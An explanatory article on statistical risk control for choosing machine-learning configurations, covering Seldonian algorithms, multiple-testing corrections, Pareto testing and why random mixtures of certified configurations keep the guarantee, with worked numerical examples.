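The group's tutorial, UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, meets this requirement by splitting the data. A search uses one part, the candidate data, to pick a single solution, which is then tested on the other part, the safety data. If the solution fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". In the code for UMass' *Safety Test*, the search receives the number of safety cases but not the cases themselves. The number helps it favour solutions with enough margin to pass. The search in UMass' *Candidate Selection* returns the solution "we believe will pass the safety test", but this prediction does not certify the solution.

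Thomas and colleagues used Seldonian algorithms to predict university grades from entrance exams, with data from 43,303 students. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions were designed to keep the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95 per cent probability, and they largely removed the bias. In 200 simulated trials of insulin treatment for diabetes, a Seldonian algorithm never proposed a change that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, while a standard algorithm often did.

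*ApproxBrain* (2026) applies this design to neural models built on maps of a brain's wiring. It bases its certificates on test runs that were not used to search for candidates, fit the approximate model that guided the search, or decide when to stop. One of its two tests puts an exact binomial limit on how often a candidate circuit fails. If a circuit has no failures in 32 runs, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is about 9 per cent.

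Separating the data makes the test runs independent of the search, but the proof also needs a p-value that is valid for a configuration fixed in advance. The other test, which limits the average loss of performance, uses a bootstrap. This method estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed runs, and its p-values are only approximately valid in small samples. Hoeffding's inequality would provide a valid p-value, but with 32 runs it adds 0.216 to the observed average loss. The tolerance was 0.05, so even a candidate with no measured loss would fail.

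## How can several configurations be tested at once?

A user who tests only one configuration has nothing to deploy if it fails, whether because the search produced a poor configuration or because the testing data happened to include unusually hard cases. Most users would rather test a shortlist and certify every configuration that passes. They may also want several certified configurations to choose from, because configurations differ in speed and cost as well as in risk.

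Testing each configuration on a shortlist at the 0.05 level brings back the problem that the split removed. Suppose the user tests five thresholds on the 500 testing cases, and all five have a risk just above 0.10 and make independent errors. Each passes with probability about 0.039, so at least one passes with probability 1 − 0.961⁵, or about 18 per cent. All five p-values are valid, and the testing data had no part in drawing up the shortlist, but the user is now using those data to choose among the five. The split protects only against the earlier search that produced the shortlist, however large that search was.

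### The family-wise error rate

Statisticians call a group of hypotheses tested together a family. In certification, the family-wise error rate is the probability that at least one configuration in the certified set has a risk above α. The aim is to keep it at or below δ, or in other words

P(every certified configuration has a risk of at most α) ≥ 1 − δ.

An empty certified set counts as meeting this condition, as abstaining did for a single configuration.

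The simplest way to get there is the Bonferroni rule, which divides the tolerance equally. With K configurations on the shortlist, the user certifies each one whose p-value is at most δ/K. To see why this works, suppose that m of the K are unsafe. A false certificate requires at least one of those m to have a p-value of δ/K or less. Each does so with probability at most δ/K, because its p-value is valid. Adding up these probabilities, as in the ceiling for the smallest of K p-values, gives

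family-wise error rate ≤ m · δ/K ≤ δ.

The proof makes no assumption about how the p-values depend on each other, so it holds even though the user runs every configuration on the same cases.

Each test becomes stricter as the shortlist grows. On 500 cases with α = 0.10, a threshold tested alone can make at most 38 errors and still pass. The limit falls to 34 on a shortlist of five and 31 on a shortlist of 20. A safe threshold with a true risk of 0.08 passes these tests about 41, 18 and 8 per cent of the time, respectively. The rule is stricter than necessary when candidates share most of their errors. In the extreme case of K identical configurations, the true family-wise error rate is at most δ/K.

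Holm's version of the rule recovers some of this loss. The user sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in turn with δ/K, δ/(K − 1), δ/(K − 2) and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its cut-off. When the first unsafe configuration is tested, all m unsafe ones remain, so the cut-off is at most δ/m. Each unsafe configuration has a p-value that small with probability at most δ/m, so the probability that any of the m passes is again at most δ.

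### Fixed sequence testing

A user who has a good idea of which configurations are safest can avoid dividing the tolerance. In fixed sequence testing, the user orders the configurations before looking at the testing data, starting with the one expected to be safest. The user then tests each in turn at the full level δ, stops at the first failure, and certifies every configuration that passed.

The proof depends only on the first unsafe configuration in the list, j. The user doesn't know which configuration this is, but it is definite because the order is fixed. Every configuration before j is safe, so certifying those is no error. The procedure stops at the first failure, so it can certify an unsafe configuration only if j passes, which requires p_j ≤ δ. Since j is unsafe and its p-value is valid, this happens with probability at most δ, however many unsafe configurations come after j.

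Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that if the list contains an unsafe configuration, the family-wise error rate is exactly P(p_j ≤ δ), so the procedure can use its whole tolerance, whereas Bonferroni usually leaves much of it unused.

Suppose that δ is 0.05 and the user has put five configurations in the order A, B, C, D, E. Their p-values on the testing data are 0.004, 0.018, 0.031, 0.072 and 0.012.

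| Rule | Cut-off | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.01 for each | A |
| Holm | 0.01, 0.0125, 0.0167, ... from the smallest p-value up | A, E |
| Fixed sequence | 0.05 for each, stop at the first failure | A, B, C |
| Fixed sequence started at both A and E | 0.025 for each, stop each run at its first failure | A, B, E |

Fixed sequence testing certifies C, with a p-value of 0.031, but stops at D and so does not certify E, even though E's p-value of 0.012 is much stronger evidence. A user who continued past D and certified E as well would be testing all five configurations at 0.05, with an error rate of up to 18 per cent, as in the earlier example.

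The last row of the table shows a variant from *Learn then Test* for users who aren't sure where the safe configurations lie. They choose several starting points in advance and divide δ among them. The run from each starting point produces a false certificate with probability at most its share of δ, so the probability of any false certificate is at most δ.

Each of the four rules is valid only if the user chose it beforehand. Running all four and keeping the longest list is another search on the testing data.

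A poor order can ruin fixed sequence testing. If the first configuration fails, the user certifies nothing, even if the other four would have passed easily. Starting with a very safe configuration makes sense, even if it is too slow or too cautious to be worth deploying, because a pass doesn't reduce the error level available for later tests.

### Where the order can come from

Sometimes the order is obvious without any data. A classifier that answers only when its confidence passes a threshold will usually make fewer mistakes as the threshold rises, so the user can start at the highest threshold and work down. The guarantee holds even if the risk doesn't move in one direction along the list, and a wrong order only reduces the power of the tests.

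The user can't sort the configurations by their p-values on the testing data. With the five p-values above, sorting gives the order A, E, B, C, D, and the procedure certifies the first four. These are exactly the configurations with p-values of 0.05 or less, so the result is the same as with no correction. The proof fails because j, the first unsafe configuration in the list, now depends on the testing data. It is the unsafe configuration with the smallest p-value, and the smallest of several p-values is at most δ far more often than any one of them.

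If there is no obvious order, the user can sort the configurations by p-values computed on the optimisation data. The order is then fixed before testing begins, so the guarantee holds for the same reason as for a single configuration. If there are several risks, the user first needs a way to test them together.

### Several limits for one configuration

Suppose a configuration is unsafe if its average error exceeds one limit or its delay exceeds another. The user can certify it with the larger of its two p-values, the same figure used earlier to rank candidates.

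The largest p-value is valid, and the proof is short. If the configuration is unsafe, it breaks at least one limit, say the one for risk i. The largest p-value can be at most u only if every p-value is, including p_i. Hence

P(largest ≤ u) ≤ P(p_i ≤ u) ≤ u.

The user needs no further correction for the number of risks, because a configuration must pass every test and extra limits can only make certification harder. Picking the best of 20 configurations is different because each one is another chance of a false certificate. The rule can be very conservative. If a configuration is exactly at both limits and the two p-values are independent and uniform, it passes at the 0.05 level with probability 0.0025.

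Some of the risks can be averages over only part of the cases. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues wanted to limit the loss of accuracy in each class of text separately. For a given class, they gave every case from the other classes a loss of exactly α, the limit. The average over all cases is then at most α exactly when the average within the class is, so the usual p-values can test the limit on that class as an ordinary risk.

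### Split fixed sequence testing

Angelopoulos and colleagues developed split fixed sequence testing for an object detector, which finds the objects in a photograph, outlines them and names them. The detector had three settings, and each affected all three risks the researchers wanted to limit. Their grid contained 6,250 combinations of settings, with no natural order.

They divided the calibration data in two and used one part only to draw a path through the grid:

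1. On this part, compute a p-value for each risk of each configuration.
2. Take a series of target values β, evenly spaced from 0 to 1.
3. For each β, find the configuration whose p-values are all closest to β, judging closeness by the p-value that is furthest away.
4. Remove repeats, and run fixed sequence testing along the resulting path on the other part of the data.

At β = 0.10, for example, a configuration with p-values of 0.09, 0.10 and 0.11 ranks above one with 0.001, 0.001 and 0.10. A configuration far inside two of its limits, like the second, is probably giving up something useful to stay there, so the path should approach all the limits together.

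This determines the order, but it doesn't account for anything the user wants beyond the limits. For example, two configurations can have nearly the same p-values even though one costs twice as much to run.

### Pareto testing

Pareto testing adds those other goals to the search. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues separate the risks, which must stay within limits, from free objectives such as the amount of computation, which the user just wants to minimize. The following invented example illustrates the method with six configurations, one risk with α = 0.10, one free objective (computation relative to the unmodified model), and δ = 0.05.

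| Configuration | Cost | Errors in 500 optimisation cases | Errors in 500 testing cases | Testing p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 22 | 25 | 0.00004 | certified |
| 2 | 0.70 | 30 | 33 | 0.005 | certified |
| 3 | 0.75 | 33 | – | – | not tested |
| 4 | 0.55 | 36 | 37 | 0.027 | certified |
| 5 | 0.60 | 44 | – | – | not tested |
| 6 | 0.50 | 41 | 43 | 0.17 | failed |

The user first finds the Pareto front on the optimisation data, the set of configurations that no other configuration beats on every objective. Configuration 3 drops out because configuration 2 is both cheaper and more accurate, and configuration 5 drops out because configuration 4 is better in the same two ways. There is little reason to test configuration 3 or 5, since the user would always prefer the one that beat it.

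Next, the user orders the remaining four by their p-values on the optimisation data, smallest first, which gives 1, 2, 4, 6. With one risk and one free objective, the risk rises along this order and the free objective improves.

The user then runs fixed sequence testing in that order on the testing data. Configurations 1, 2 and 4 pass and configuration 6 fails. Of the certified configurations, configuration 4 does best on the free objective, with a cost of 0.55, so the user picks it. Applying Bonferroni to the same four configurations would have set the cut-off at 0.0125 and certified only configurations 1 and 2, and the better of those has a cost of 0.70.

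If there are several free objectives, the last step may leave a set of certified configurations with different trade-offs. The user can deploy any of them or a random mixture.

The front comes from a finite sample, so it may leave out a configuration that is truly better than the ones it contains. Like any flaw in the search, this can make the user miss a good configuration but can't raise the error rate. The user therefore doesn't have to evaluate every configuration to find the front. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues got reasonable results from an off-the-shelf optimiser that evaluated only 50 configurations, although evaluating the full grid gave better results at some risk limits.

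A sequel by Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2023), *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization*, argues that even the front is too much to search for in full. Configurations at one end are safe but wasteful, and those at the other have almost no chance of passing. When each evaluation means retraining a large network, testing either kind wastes computation. Its method concentrates the search on the region of the front worth exploring, which it works out from the sample sizes, the limits and the tolerance.

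### The 2022 experiments

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tested Pareto testing on BERT-base, a 2018 language model with 12 layers, each containing 12 attention heads (components that relate words to one another). The model is dated, but the comparison between methods is still informative. They used five tasks: judging film reviews, sorting news by topic, matching questions with answers, spotting duplicate questions, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

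The grid of 6,480 configurations combined 18 thresholds for removing attention heads, 20 for dropping words and 18 for stopping early. The main risk was the loss of accuracy compared with the full model. A case counted as a loss when the full model was right and the reduced one was wrong. The reverse counted as zero rather than as a gain, which kept every loss between 0 and 1 and made the test slightly stricter. The tolerance δ was 0.1, and most results were averages over 50 to 100 random splits.

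Two of the methods had no guarantee, and both broke the tolerance. One was the method with uncorrected p-values, described earlier. The other picked the configuration that used the least computation among those whose measured loss of accuracy was below the limit. As expected, both found configurations that used less computation than the ones Pareto testing found, but Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues report that the difference was not large.

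Pareto testing was compared with three other valid methods. The first was split fixed sequence testing, with configurations ordered here by p-value. The second was sequential graphical testing, which spreads the tolerance over a grid and, when a configuration is certified, passes its share on to its neighbours. The third, the low-risk path, starts from the full model and moves towards a promising configuration, always taking the safest next step. The table gives the average speed-up over the full model, measured in arithmetic operations, when the limit on lost accuracy was 5 percentage points.

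| Method | News topics | Film reviews | Questions and answers | Duplicate questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto testing | 3.00 | 4.82 | 1.59 | 2.18 |
| Low-risk path | 2.95 | 4.20 | 1.56 | 2.16 |
| Graphical testing | 2.89 | 4.45 | 1.59 | 2.16 |
| Split fixed sequence | 2.38 | 1.99 | 1.50 | 2.15 |

Pareto testing was the fastest or joint fastest on every task, though often by very little, and the figures come from only ten splits. The large gap is on film reviews, where split fixed sequence testing was less than half as fast as Pareto testing. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues explain that ordering by p-value alone ignores how much computation configurations of similar accuracy need, so the sequence may stop before it reaches those that need little. With a stricter limit of 2.5 points, graphical testing was slightly faster than Pareto testing on two of the four tasks.

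Pareto testing had almost no advantage in the reverse problem, which limits computation and minimises the loss of accuracy. With computation limited to 10 per cent of the full model's, Pareto testing lost 13 points of accuracy on questions and answers, against 15 for split fixed sequence testing and 14 for graphical testing. On news topics and film reviews, all three methods lost the same amount. The evidence therefore favours Pareto testing mainly for problems where many configurations are about equally safe but differ widely in something else the user cares about.

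### Leaving a limit out

A certificate covers only the limits that the user tested. Farzaneh and Simeone show how much this can matter, using a scheduler that divides a wireless network's capacity among its users. Four settings control the weight the scheduler gives to signal quality, queue length, waiting time and fairness. The two classes of traffic had average delay limits of 10 milliseconds (class 1) and 12 milliseconds (class 2), and δ was 0.1.

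Controlling only the class 1 delay led to a configuration that broke the class 2 limit in 83 per cent of 100 runs. Controlling only the class 2 delay led to one that broke the class 1 limit in 87 per cent. Pareto testing, which tested both limits using the largest p-value, kept both delays under control. The single-limit tests worked as intended, but a scheduler that speeds up one class tends to slow the other, and a search that ignores the second class does nothing to prevent this.

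### Choosing within the certified set

In the last step of Pareto testing, the user can compare the certified configurations on the same testing data that certified them. This doesn't break the rule that the testing data must not influence the choice, because the guarantee already covers every configuration the user could choose.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the certified set contains no unsafe configuration. The user can therefore pick the cheapest, the one with the fewest testing errors or a personal favourite, and the probability that the pick is unsafe is still at most δ. Angelopoulos and colleagues write that the user can optimise another measure on the same data "without concern about double-dipping".

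Farzaneh and Simeone did this in their experiment with images of clothing. They tested 12 configurations on 10,000 cases, with a risk limit of 0.20 and a tolerance of 0.20, so the Bonferroni cut-off was about 0.017. In one representative run, eight configurations had measured error rates above 0.20 and failed. The other four passed with p-values below 10⁻¹². They then chose the one of those four with the lowest error rate on the same 10,000 cases, which was 0.161.

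The user can pick any certified configuration and keep the guarantee on its risk, but selection can still bias its measured compute and risk. If the user picks the certified configuration with the lowest measured compute, that measurement will be too low on average, for the same reason that the winner's measured risk was too low when the user chose it from 20 thresholds. Suppose ten certified configurations all have a true average compute of 0.50, and the compute for a single case has a standard deviation of 0.2, because easy texts let the model stop early. Over 500 cases, each measured average has a standard error of about 0.009. If the ten averages are independent, the lowest will be about 0.486. The measured risk is also too low on average, because a configuration needed a low error count to be certified.

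A bias of this size is often harmless, and it shrinks when the configurations' compute use rises and falls together. A user who needs an accurate figure should measure the chosen configuration again on new cases. This is easy because measuring compute use doesn't require labels. If compute use must stay within a firm limit, it should be one of the tested risks rather than a free objective.

### Tolerating a share of mistakes

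With hundreds of candidates, it can be hard to keep every unsafe configuration out of the certified set. An alternative is to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of the certified set that is unsafe, counting an empty set as zero. At the same δ, this requirement is never stricter than the family-wise one, because the share is at most 1 and is above 0 only when the set contains an unsafe configuration. If every candidate is unsafe, the two rates are equal.

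The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The user sorts the K p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kδ/K, and certifies the configurations with the k smallest p-values. For the five p-values above, the cut-offs are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure certifies A, E, B and C. Farzaneh and Simeone give its guarantee for independent p-values, but configurations tested on the same cases seldom have independent p-values. A version whose guarantee holds under any dependence divides δ by 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/K, which is about 2.28 here, and certifies only A.

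Farzaneh and Simeone use this looser standard in reliability-graph Pareto testing. It replaces the single ordered list with a graph whose arrows run from configurations the user expects to be more reliable to those expected to be less reliable. The user builds the graph from the optimisation data and any prior knowledge, then tests level by level on the testing data. When a configuration fails, everything below it is ruled out, but testing continues along the other branches, whereas a fixed sequence ends at the first failure. The guarantee holds even if the prior knowledge is wrong.

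One experiment applied the graph method to 100 prompts that asked a small Llama 3 model whether a film review was positive or negative. The error limit was 20 per cent, δ was 0.1, and the optimisation and testing data had 1,000 reviews each. Another language model, GPT-4 Turbo, supplied the prior knowledge by judging which of two prompts was more likely to get a correct answer. Over 100 splits of the data, the graph method consistently found shorter certified prompts than ordinary Pareto testing or *Learn then Test*. Shorter prompts take less computation to run.

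However, the weaker guarantee doesn't cover deploying the shortest prompt in the certified set, as the user did next. Suppose a procedure always certifies ten prompts, and only the shortest is unsafe. Its false discovery rate is 10 per cent, which meets the requirement, but a user who deploys the shortest prompt gets an unsafe one every time. The example is extreme, but the danger is realistic because the cheapest configurations in a certified set tend to be the ones closest to the limit. A user who picks from the set uniformly at random gets an unsafe prompt with probability equal to the false discovery rate. Anyone who wants to choose freely and deploy a single configuration needs family-wise control.

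## Why does a random mixture of certified configurations keep the guarantee?

Suppose a user has certified two configurations with family-wise control at a risk limit of 0.10. Configuration A has a risk of 0.09 and uses 40 units of computation per case. Configuration B has a risk of 0.06 and uses 70. The user has an average of 55 units available per case, so B uses too much computation, while A leaves some unused and makes 50% more errors than B. The user can instead toss a fair coin for each new case, running A on heads and B on tails. This mixture uses an average of 55 units per case and has a risk of 0.075.

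A random mixture is a rule of this kind. For each new case, it draws one configuration at random, with fixed probabilities, or weights, that don't depend on the case. If a share w of the cases goes to A, the risk is 0.06 + 0.03w and the cost is 70 − 30w. Meeting a budget of 50 would therefore require sending two thirds of the cases to A, for a risk of 0.08.

The user has tested A and B but not the coin-tossing rule. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues prove, as a corollary of their result on Pareto testing, that any random mixture of the certified configurations stays within the same risk limits with the same probability, so the rule doesn't need a separate test.

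Mixing helps only a user who cares about more than one thing. If only cost mattered among certified configurations, A would be the best choice, because an average can't be lower than the lowest cost in it. A third certified configuration might also make mixing pointless. With a cost of 55, it would beat the even mixture of A and B if its risk were 0.07, but not if its risk were 0.08.

### The proof

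Let the certified configurations have risks R₁, ..., R_m and let the mixture use weights w₁, ..., w_m, which add up to 1. Suppose the draw picks configuration j for a new case. The draw ignored the case, so this is still an ordinary case from the usual source, and the expected loss on it is R_j. Averaging over the possible draws gives

risk of the mixture = w₁R₁ + ... + w_mR_m.

A weighted average is never higher than the largest number in it. If every certified configuration has a risk of at most α, the mixture does too. Let E be the event that every certified configuration is within the limit. Family-wise control means that E has probability at least 1 − δ, so

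P(risk of the mixture ≤ α) ≥ P(E) ≥ 1 − δ.

If there are several risks with separate limits, the same argument works for each of them, and E already covers them all.

Mixing doesn't use up any of the failure tolerance, because a mixture can exceed the limit only if at least one of its configurations does. Sometimes the mixture stays within the limit even when one configuration exceeds it. For example, if A's certificate is false and its true risk is 0.12, an even mixture of A and B still has a risk of 0.09.

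The event E doesn't depend on the weights. When E holds, every mixture of the certified configurations is within the limit. The user can therefore choose the weights after seeing the test results, and can change them later if computation becomes cheaper. Picking a single certified configuration is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

The guarantee applies to the limit of 0.10, not to the figure of 0.075. A user who sees only measured risks of 0.09 and 0.06 can estimate the mixture's risk from them, but the estimate will be somewhat too low on average because the configurations had to score well to be certified. The actual cost also varies with the coin tosses. Over 1,000 cases, the split between A and B typically shifts the average cost by about half a unit.

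The formula for the mixture's risk also shows how often a user can try an untested configuration without losing the guarantee. Suppose the user has certified every other configuration in the mixture at a stricter limit of 0.08 and uses the untested one on 2 per cent of new cases. Even if it gets all of those cases wrong, the overall risk is at most 0.98 × 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.0984, which is still below 0.10.

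### Testing the mixture itself

A user who knows the weights in advance can also test the mixture as one configuration. For each testing case, the user draws A or B with the chosen weights, runs only that configuration, and records whether it erred. If the loss is always 0 or 1, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution with error probability equal to the mixture's risk, so the exact test applies as usual.

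Testing the mixture itself can be much easier to pass than testing each configuration separately. With 500 testing cases and δ = 0.05, a configuration may make at most 38 errors. A has a true risk of 0.09 and would pass only about 15 per cent of the time, so the user could seldom certify both A and B. The even mixture has a risk of 0.075 and would pass about 58 per cent of the time. A mixture can even include a configuration that is unsafe alone, since risks of 0.12 and 0.04, for example, average to 0.08. However, the user cannot change the weights afterwards, because the certificate covers only the mixture that was tested.

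*Safe to Stop?* (Wu and Rus, 2026) took this approach with an AI agent that diagnoses abdominal pain. After each test result, a controller accepts the agent's diagnosis, lets the agent order another test, or refers the case for review. Wu and Rus wanted at most 25 per cent of the accepted diagnoses to be wrong and at least 70 per cent of patients to get a diagnosis from the agent. They used 165 patient records to find the cheapest mixture of stopping rules that met two stricter targets, an error rate of at most 20 per cent and coverage of at least 80 per cent. If any mixture meets both targets, at least one of the best mixtures uses three rules or fewer, because there are only two targets and the requirement that the weights add up to 1. Theirs used three, with weights of about 0.32, 0.04 and 0.63.

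They then froze the weights and applied the mixture to 367 other patients. It accepted 280 diagnoses, of which 51 were wrong, and the larger of the two p-values was 0.004. On a further 367 patients, the mixture's average cost was 5.57 and the best single rule's was 6.47, where ordering every test costs 51.9. The error rates were similar, at 16.9 per cent for the mixture and 17.5 per cent for the single rule.

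These numbers don't amount to a certificate, because Wu and Rus had already seen the labels of both groups while developing the method. They acknowledge this and call their results exploratory. The optimised weights also seem fragile. When Wu and Rus repeated the design on 20 different splits of the development data, the mixture passed in only 6, while the single rule passed in 15. Giving the same three rules equal weights lowered the cost further, to 4.59, but that version missed the stricter design targets. The study illustrates well how to test a mixture, but it gives little reason to prefer finely tuned weights to a simple rule.

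Wu and Rus also point out two ways to spoil the test. One is to fit the weights on the data used to test the mixture, which is the original problem of choosing and certifying on the same cases. The other is to draw one configuration at random and use it for the whole testing sample. For example, an even mixture of two configurations with risks of 0.02 and 0.22 has a risk of 0.12, which is above the limit. If one coin toss decides which configuration handles all 500 testing cases, half the time it will be the one with a risk of 0.02. That configuration makes about 10 errors and passes easily, so the user would falsely certify the mixture about 50 per cent of the time.

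### Separate certificates are not enough

The proof for weights chosen after testing requires all the certificates to hold at the same time with probability 1 − δ. If the user certified k configurations separately, each with failure probability δ, the probability that all the certificates hold may be as low as 1 − kδ, so a mixture of the configurations has a failure probability of up to kδ.

In the earlier example of five unsafe thresholds, each tested at the 0.05 level, at least one passed about 18 per cent of the time. Any mixture of unsafe thresholds is also unsafe, so a user who mixes whichever ones pass will deploy an unsafe rule just as often. Likewise, if a company mixes a configuration it certified last year with one a supplier certified this year, and each certificate has a 5 per cent failure probability, the combination has a failure probability of up to 10 per cent.

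Controlling the false discovery rate doesn't guarantee that a mixture stays within the risk limit either. In the earlier example, a procedure with a false discovery rate of 10 per cent always certified ten configurations, one of them unsafe. Suppose the limit is 0.10, the nine safe configurations each have a risk of 0.09 and the unsafe one has a risk of 0.30. If a user picks one of the ten at random for each case, the overall risk is 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.111, which exceeds the limit every time the procedure is run.

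The false discovery rate is the expected share of certified configurations that are unsafe, so it doesn't reflect how unsafe they are. Since no loss exceeds 1, an equal mixture of the certified configurations has a risk of at most α + (1 − α)V, where V is the unsafe share. The expected value of V is at most δ, so the mixture's risk is at most α + (1 − α)δ on average over batches of testing data. When α and δ are both 0.10, this bound is 0.19, which is probably too high for someone who asked for 0.10.

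### The draw has to ignore the case

Suppose two types of case are equally common. Configuration A errs on 2 per cent of the first type and 18 per cent of the second, and configuration B does the reverse. Each has a risk of 0.10, so both are within the limit, and so is any random mixture of them. But a rule that sends the first type to B and the second type to A has a risk of 0.18.

This rule uses A and B equally often, like the coin toss. The proof fails because every case sent to A is now of the second type, on which A's expected loss is 0.18 instead of 0.10. The risk of any routing rule still has a weak upper bound of kα, because the loss on any case is at most the sum of the losses that all k configurations would have had on it. Two configurations with risks of 0.10 can reach 0.20 if they err on different cases and the rule always picks the one that errs.

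Few people would build such a rule on purpose, but they might do it by accident if they send long documents to the cheaper configuration, or switch to it when the queue is long. If hard cases tend to arrive at busy times, queue length is correlated with difficulty. Letting people resubmit a case until they like the answer causes a similar problem, because the configuration that gives the final answer then depends on how the earlier ones handled that case. Strict alternation between A and B is harmless as long as the order of arrival is unrelated to the type of case.

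A related mistake can occur in systems that gather information in stages. In *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition*, Baghi (2026) studied models that start with some of their inputs, such as one lead of an electrocardiogram, and acquire more when needed. The user certifies the answers given at each stage separately. In Baghi's example, some cases stop at the first stage with confident but wrong answers, and the rest continue to the second stage, where the answers are always right. The test correctly certifies the second stage but not the first.

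The user now has to decide what to do with cases that stop at the uncertified first stage. Declining to answer them is safe, because the second stage still receives exactly the cases it received in testing. Sending them on to the second stage is less safe than it seems, because that stage then receives a group of cases it never received in testing, and its certificate no longer applies. Baghi's rule is that the restriction "must suppress answers, not redirect traffic".

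Routing can also keep the risk low. In the example with two types, the opposite rule would have a risk of only 0.02. But a routing rule is a new configuration, so the user has to put it on the list of candidates before testing. Baghi calculates how many more cases this requires for a system with eight possible stopping points and 20 candidate cut-offs, with α and δ both at 0.10. Under a standard correction for all the candidates, a stopping point needs at least 71 answered cases without an error before its answers can be certified. Allowing each of the eight points either to stop or to pass cases on multiplies the number of candidates by 256 and adds 53 cases to that requirement.

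### Which limits survive mixing

So far the limit has been on the average loss, but users may want to limit something else, such as the worst delays or the variation between cases. The corollary holds only if mixing acceptable configurations always gives an acceptable result. The table gives an example for each of six kinds of limit, with two configurations that respect the limit and an even mixture of them.

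| Limit | First configuration | Second configuration | Even mixture | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss at most 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.075 | yes |
| At most 5% of delays above 30 milliseconds | 4% | 2% | 3% | yes |
| At most 10% of flagged cases flagged wrongly | 10% | 4% | 5% | yes |
| Error rates of two groups at most 0.05 apart | first group 0.04 higher | second group 0.04 higher | equal | yes |
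| Variance of the loss at most 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | no |
| Average loss in the worst half of cases at most 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 | no |

A random mixture keeps the limit on delays because the share of cases above a fixed value is the average of a loss that is 1 for a late case and 0 otherwise. It also keeps limits on percentiles, which can be restated as limits on a share. For example, Farzaneh and Simeone describe a version of certified tuning that limits a high percentile of the delay in a wireless network. Requiring the 95th percentile to be at most 30 milliseconds is the same as requiring at most 5 per cent of delays to be longer than that.

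Ratios such as precision, the share of flagged cases that deserved the flag, need a little more care. In the table, the first configuration flags 10 per cent of all cases and flags 1 per cent wrongly, so a tenth of its flags are wrong. The second flags 50 per cent and flags 2 per cent wrongly. The mixture flags 30 per cent and flags 1.5 per cent wrongly, so 5 per cent of its flags are wrong. This isn't the halfway point between 10 and 4 per cent, because the second configuration contributes more of the flags. But the limit still holds, since

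wrong flags ÷ all flags ≤ α

is the same condition as

wrong flags − α × all flags ≤ 0,

and the left side of the second line is an ordinary average. Wu and Rus used this form to choose their weights. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues do something equivalent for models that may abstain, by giving every abstention a loss of exactly α.

Variance, however, can be higher in a mixture than in any of its configurations. One configuration in the table always has a loss of 0 and the other always has a loss of 1, so each has zero variance, but an equal mixture of them has a variance of 0.25. In general, a mixture's variance is the weighted average of the separate variances plus the variance of the configurations' average losses. For example, if a user randomly mixes a system that always answers in one second with another that always answers in three, the response times become unpredictable.

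In the last row, the first configuration has a loss of 0.2 on every case. The second has a loss of 1 on a tenth of cases and 0 on the rest, so the average over its worst half is 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2. In the even mixture, 5 per cent of all cases have a loss of 1, 50 per cent have a loss of 0.2, and 45 per cent have a loss of 0. The worst half is made up of the 5 per cent with a loss of 1 and another 45 per cent with a loss of 0.2, so its average is (0.05 + 0.09) ÷ 0.5, or 0.28.

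Banks and regulators use this average over a fixed share of the worst cases and call it expected shortfall. Tselishchev (2019) proved in *On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall* that the expected shortfall of a mixture is never below the weighted average of the separate values. This holds for the worst half because the two configurations' own worst halves together make up half of the mixture's cases, and their average loss is the weighted average of the separate values. The mixture's true worst half has an average loss at least as high as that of any other half, including this combined one. In the example, the combined half includes cases in which the second configuration had no loss, and replacing them with cases that have a loss of 0.2 raises the average.

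A user who needs a limit on variance or expected shortfall can still fix the weights and test the mixture directly, with a p-value that is valid for that measure. The user can instead limit the share of cases with a loss above some value, since that limit still holds after mixing.

### Mixing is different from averaging

The corollary covers a rule that runs A on some cases and B on others, but not a configuration whose settings lie halfway between those of A and B. If A blocks messages with a score above 0.4 and B blocks those above 0.8, a threshold of 0.6 is a third configuration with its own risk, and the user has to test it.

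When configurations have several settings, it can be hard to predict how their average will perform. Suppose A removes many of a language model's attention heads but keeps all the words of the input, while B keeps the heads and drops many words. Averaging their thresholds gives a configuration that removes some of both, and neither certificate covers the combined effect. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues stress that these settings do not affect performance independently.

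Averaging the outputs can also fail. For example, one configuration might always steer a vehicle left around an obstacle straight ahead, while another always steers right. Both are safe, and so is a random mixture, since it always does one or the other. But the average of the two steering commands drives the vehicle straight into the obstacle.

Losses such as squared error, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, are an exception. For any single case, the squared error of an averaged prediction is at most the average of the separate squared errors. The averaged prediction therefore has no higher risk than the mixture, and the guarantee still holds. But the user has to run both configurations on every case, which in the opening example would take 110 units instead of 55.

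In finance, an investor who splits money equally between two assets has a loss equal to the average of their losses, while one who tosses a coin and puts everything in a single asset has a mixture of the two loss distributions. Tselishchev shows that the first investor's expected shortfall is never higher than the second's. If the two loss patterns in the last row of the table came from assets, splitting the money equally would make the worst half average 0.20 instead of 0.28. Averaging a model's settings doesn't guarantee this benefit, because its losses may not average along with them.

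### What the guarantee means for one person

The coin sends each person's case either to A, where the average risk is 0.09, or to B, where it is 0.06. If the user certified A and B together, then with probability at least 1 − δ both configurations are within the limit, whichever one a person's case goes to. A certificate for the mixture alone doesn't ensure this, because one configuration could have a risk of 0.12 as long as the others are low enough to keep the mixture's average within the limit.

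Neither kind of certificate limits the risk for a particular person. In the example with two types of case, a random mixture with equal weights gives everyone a 10 per cent chance of an error before the coin toss. Afterwards, someone with a case of the second type faces an 18 per cent chance under A and 2 per cent under B. If A gets the case wrong, B would quite likely have got it right, and the only explanation the user can offer is the coin toss. The user should at least record each draw, because otherwise nobody can reproduce the decision or check that the draw didn't depend on the case.

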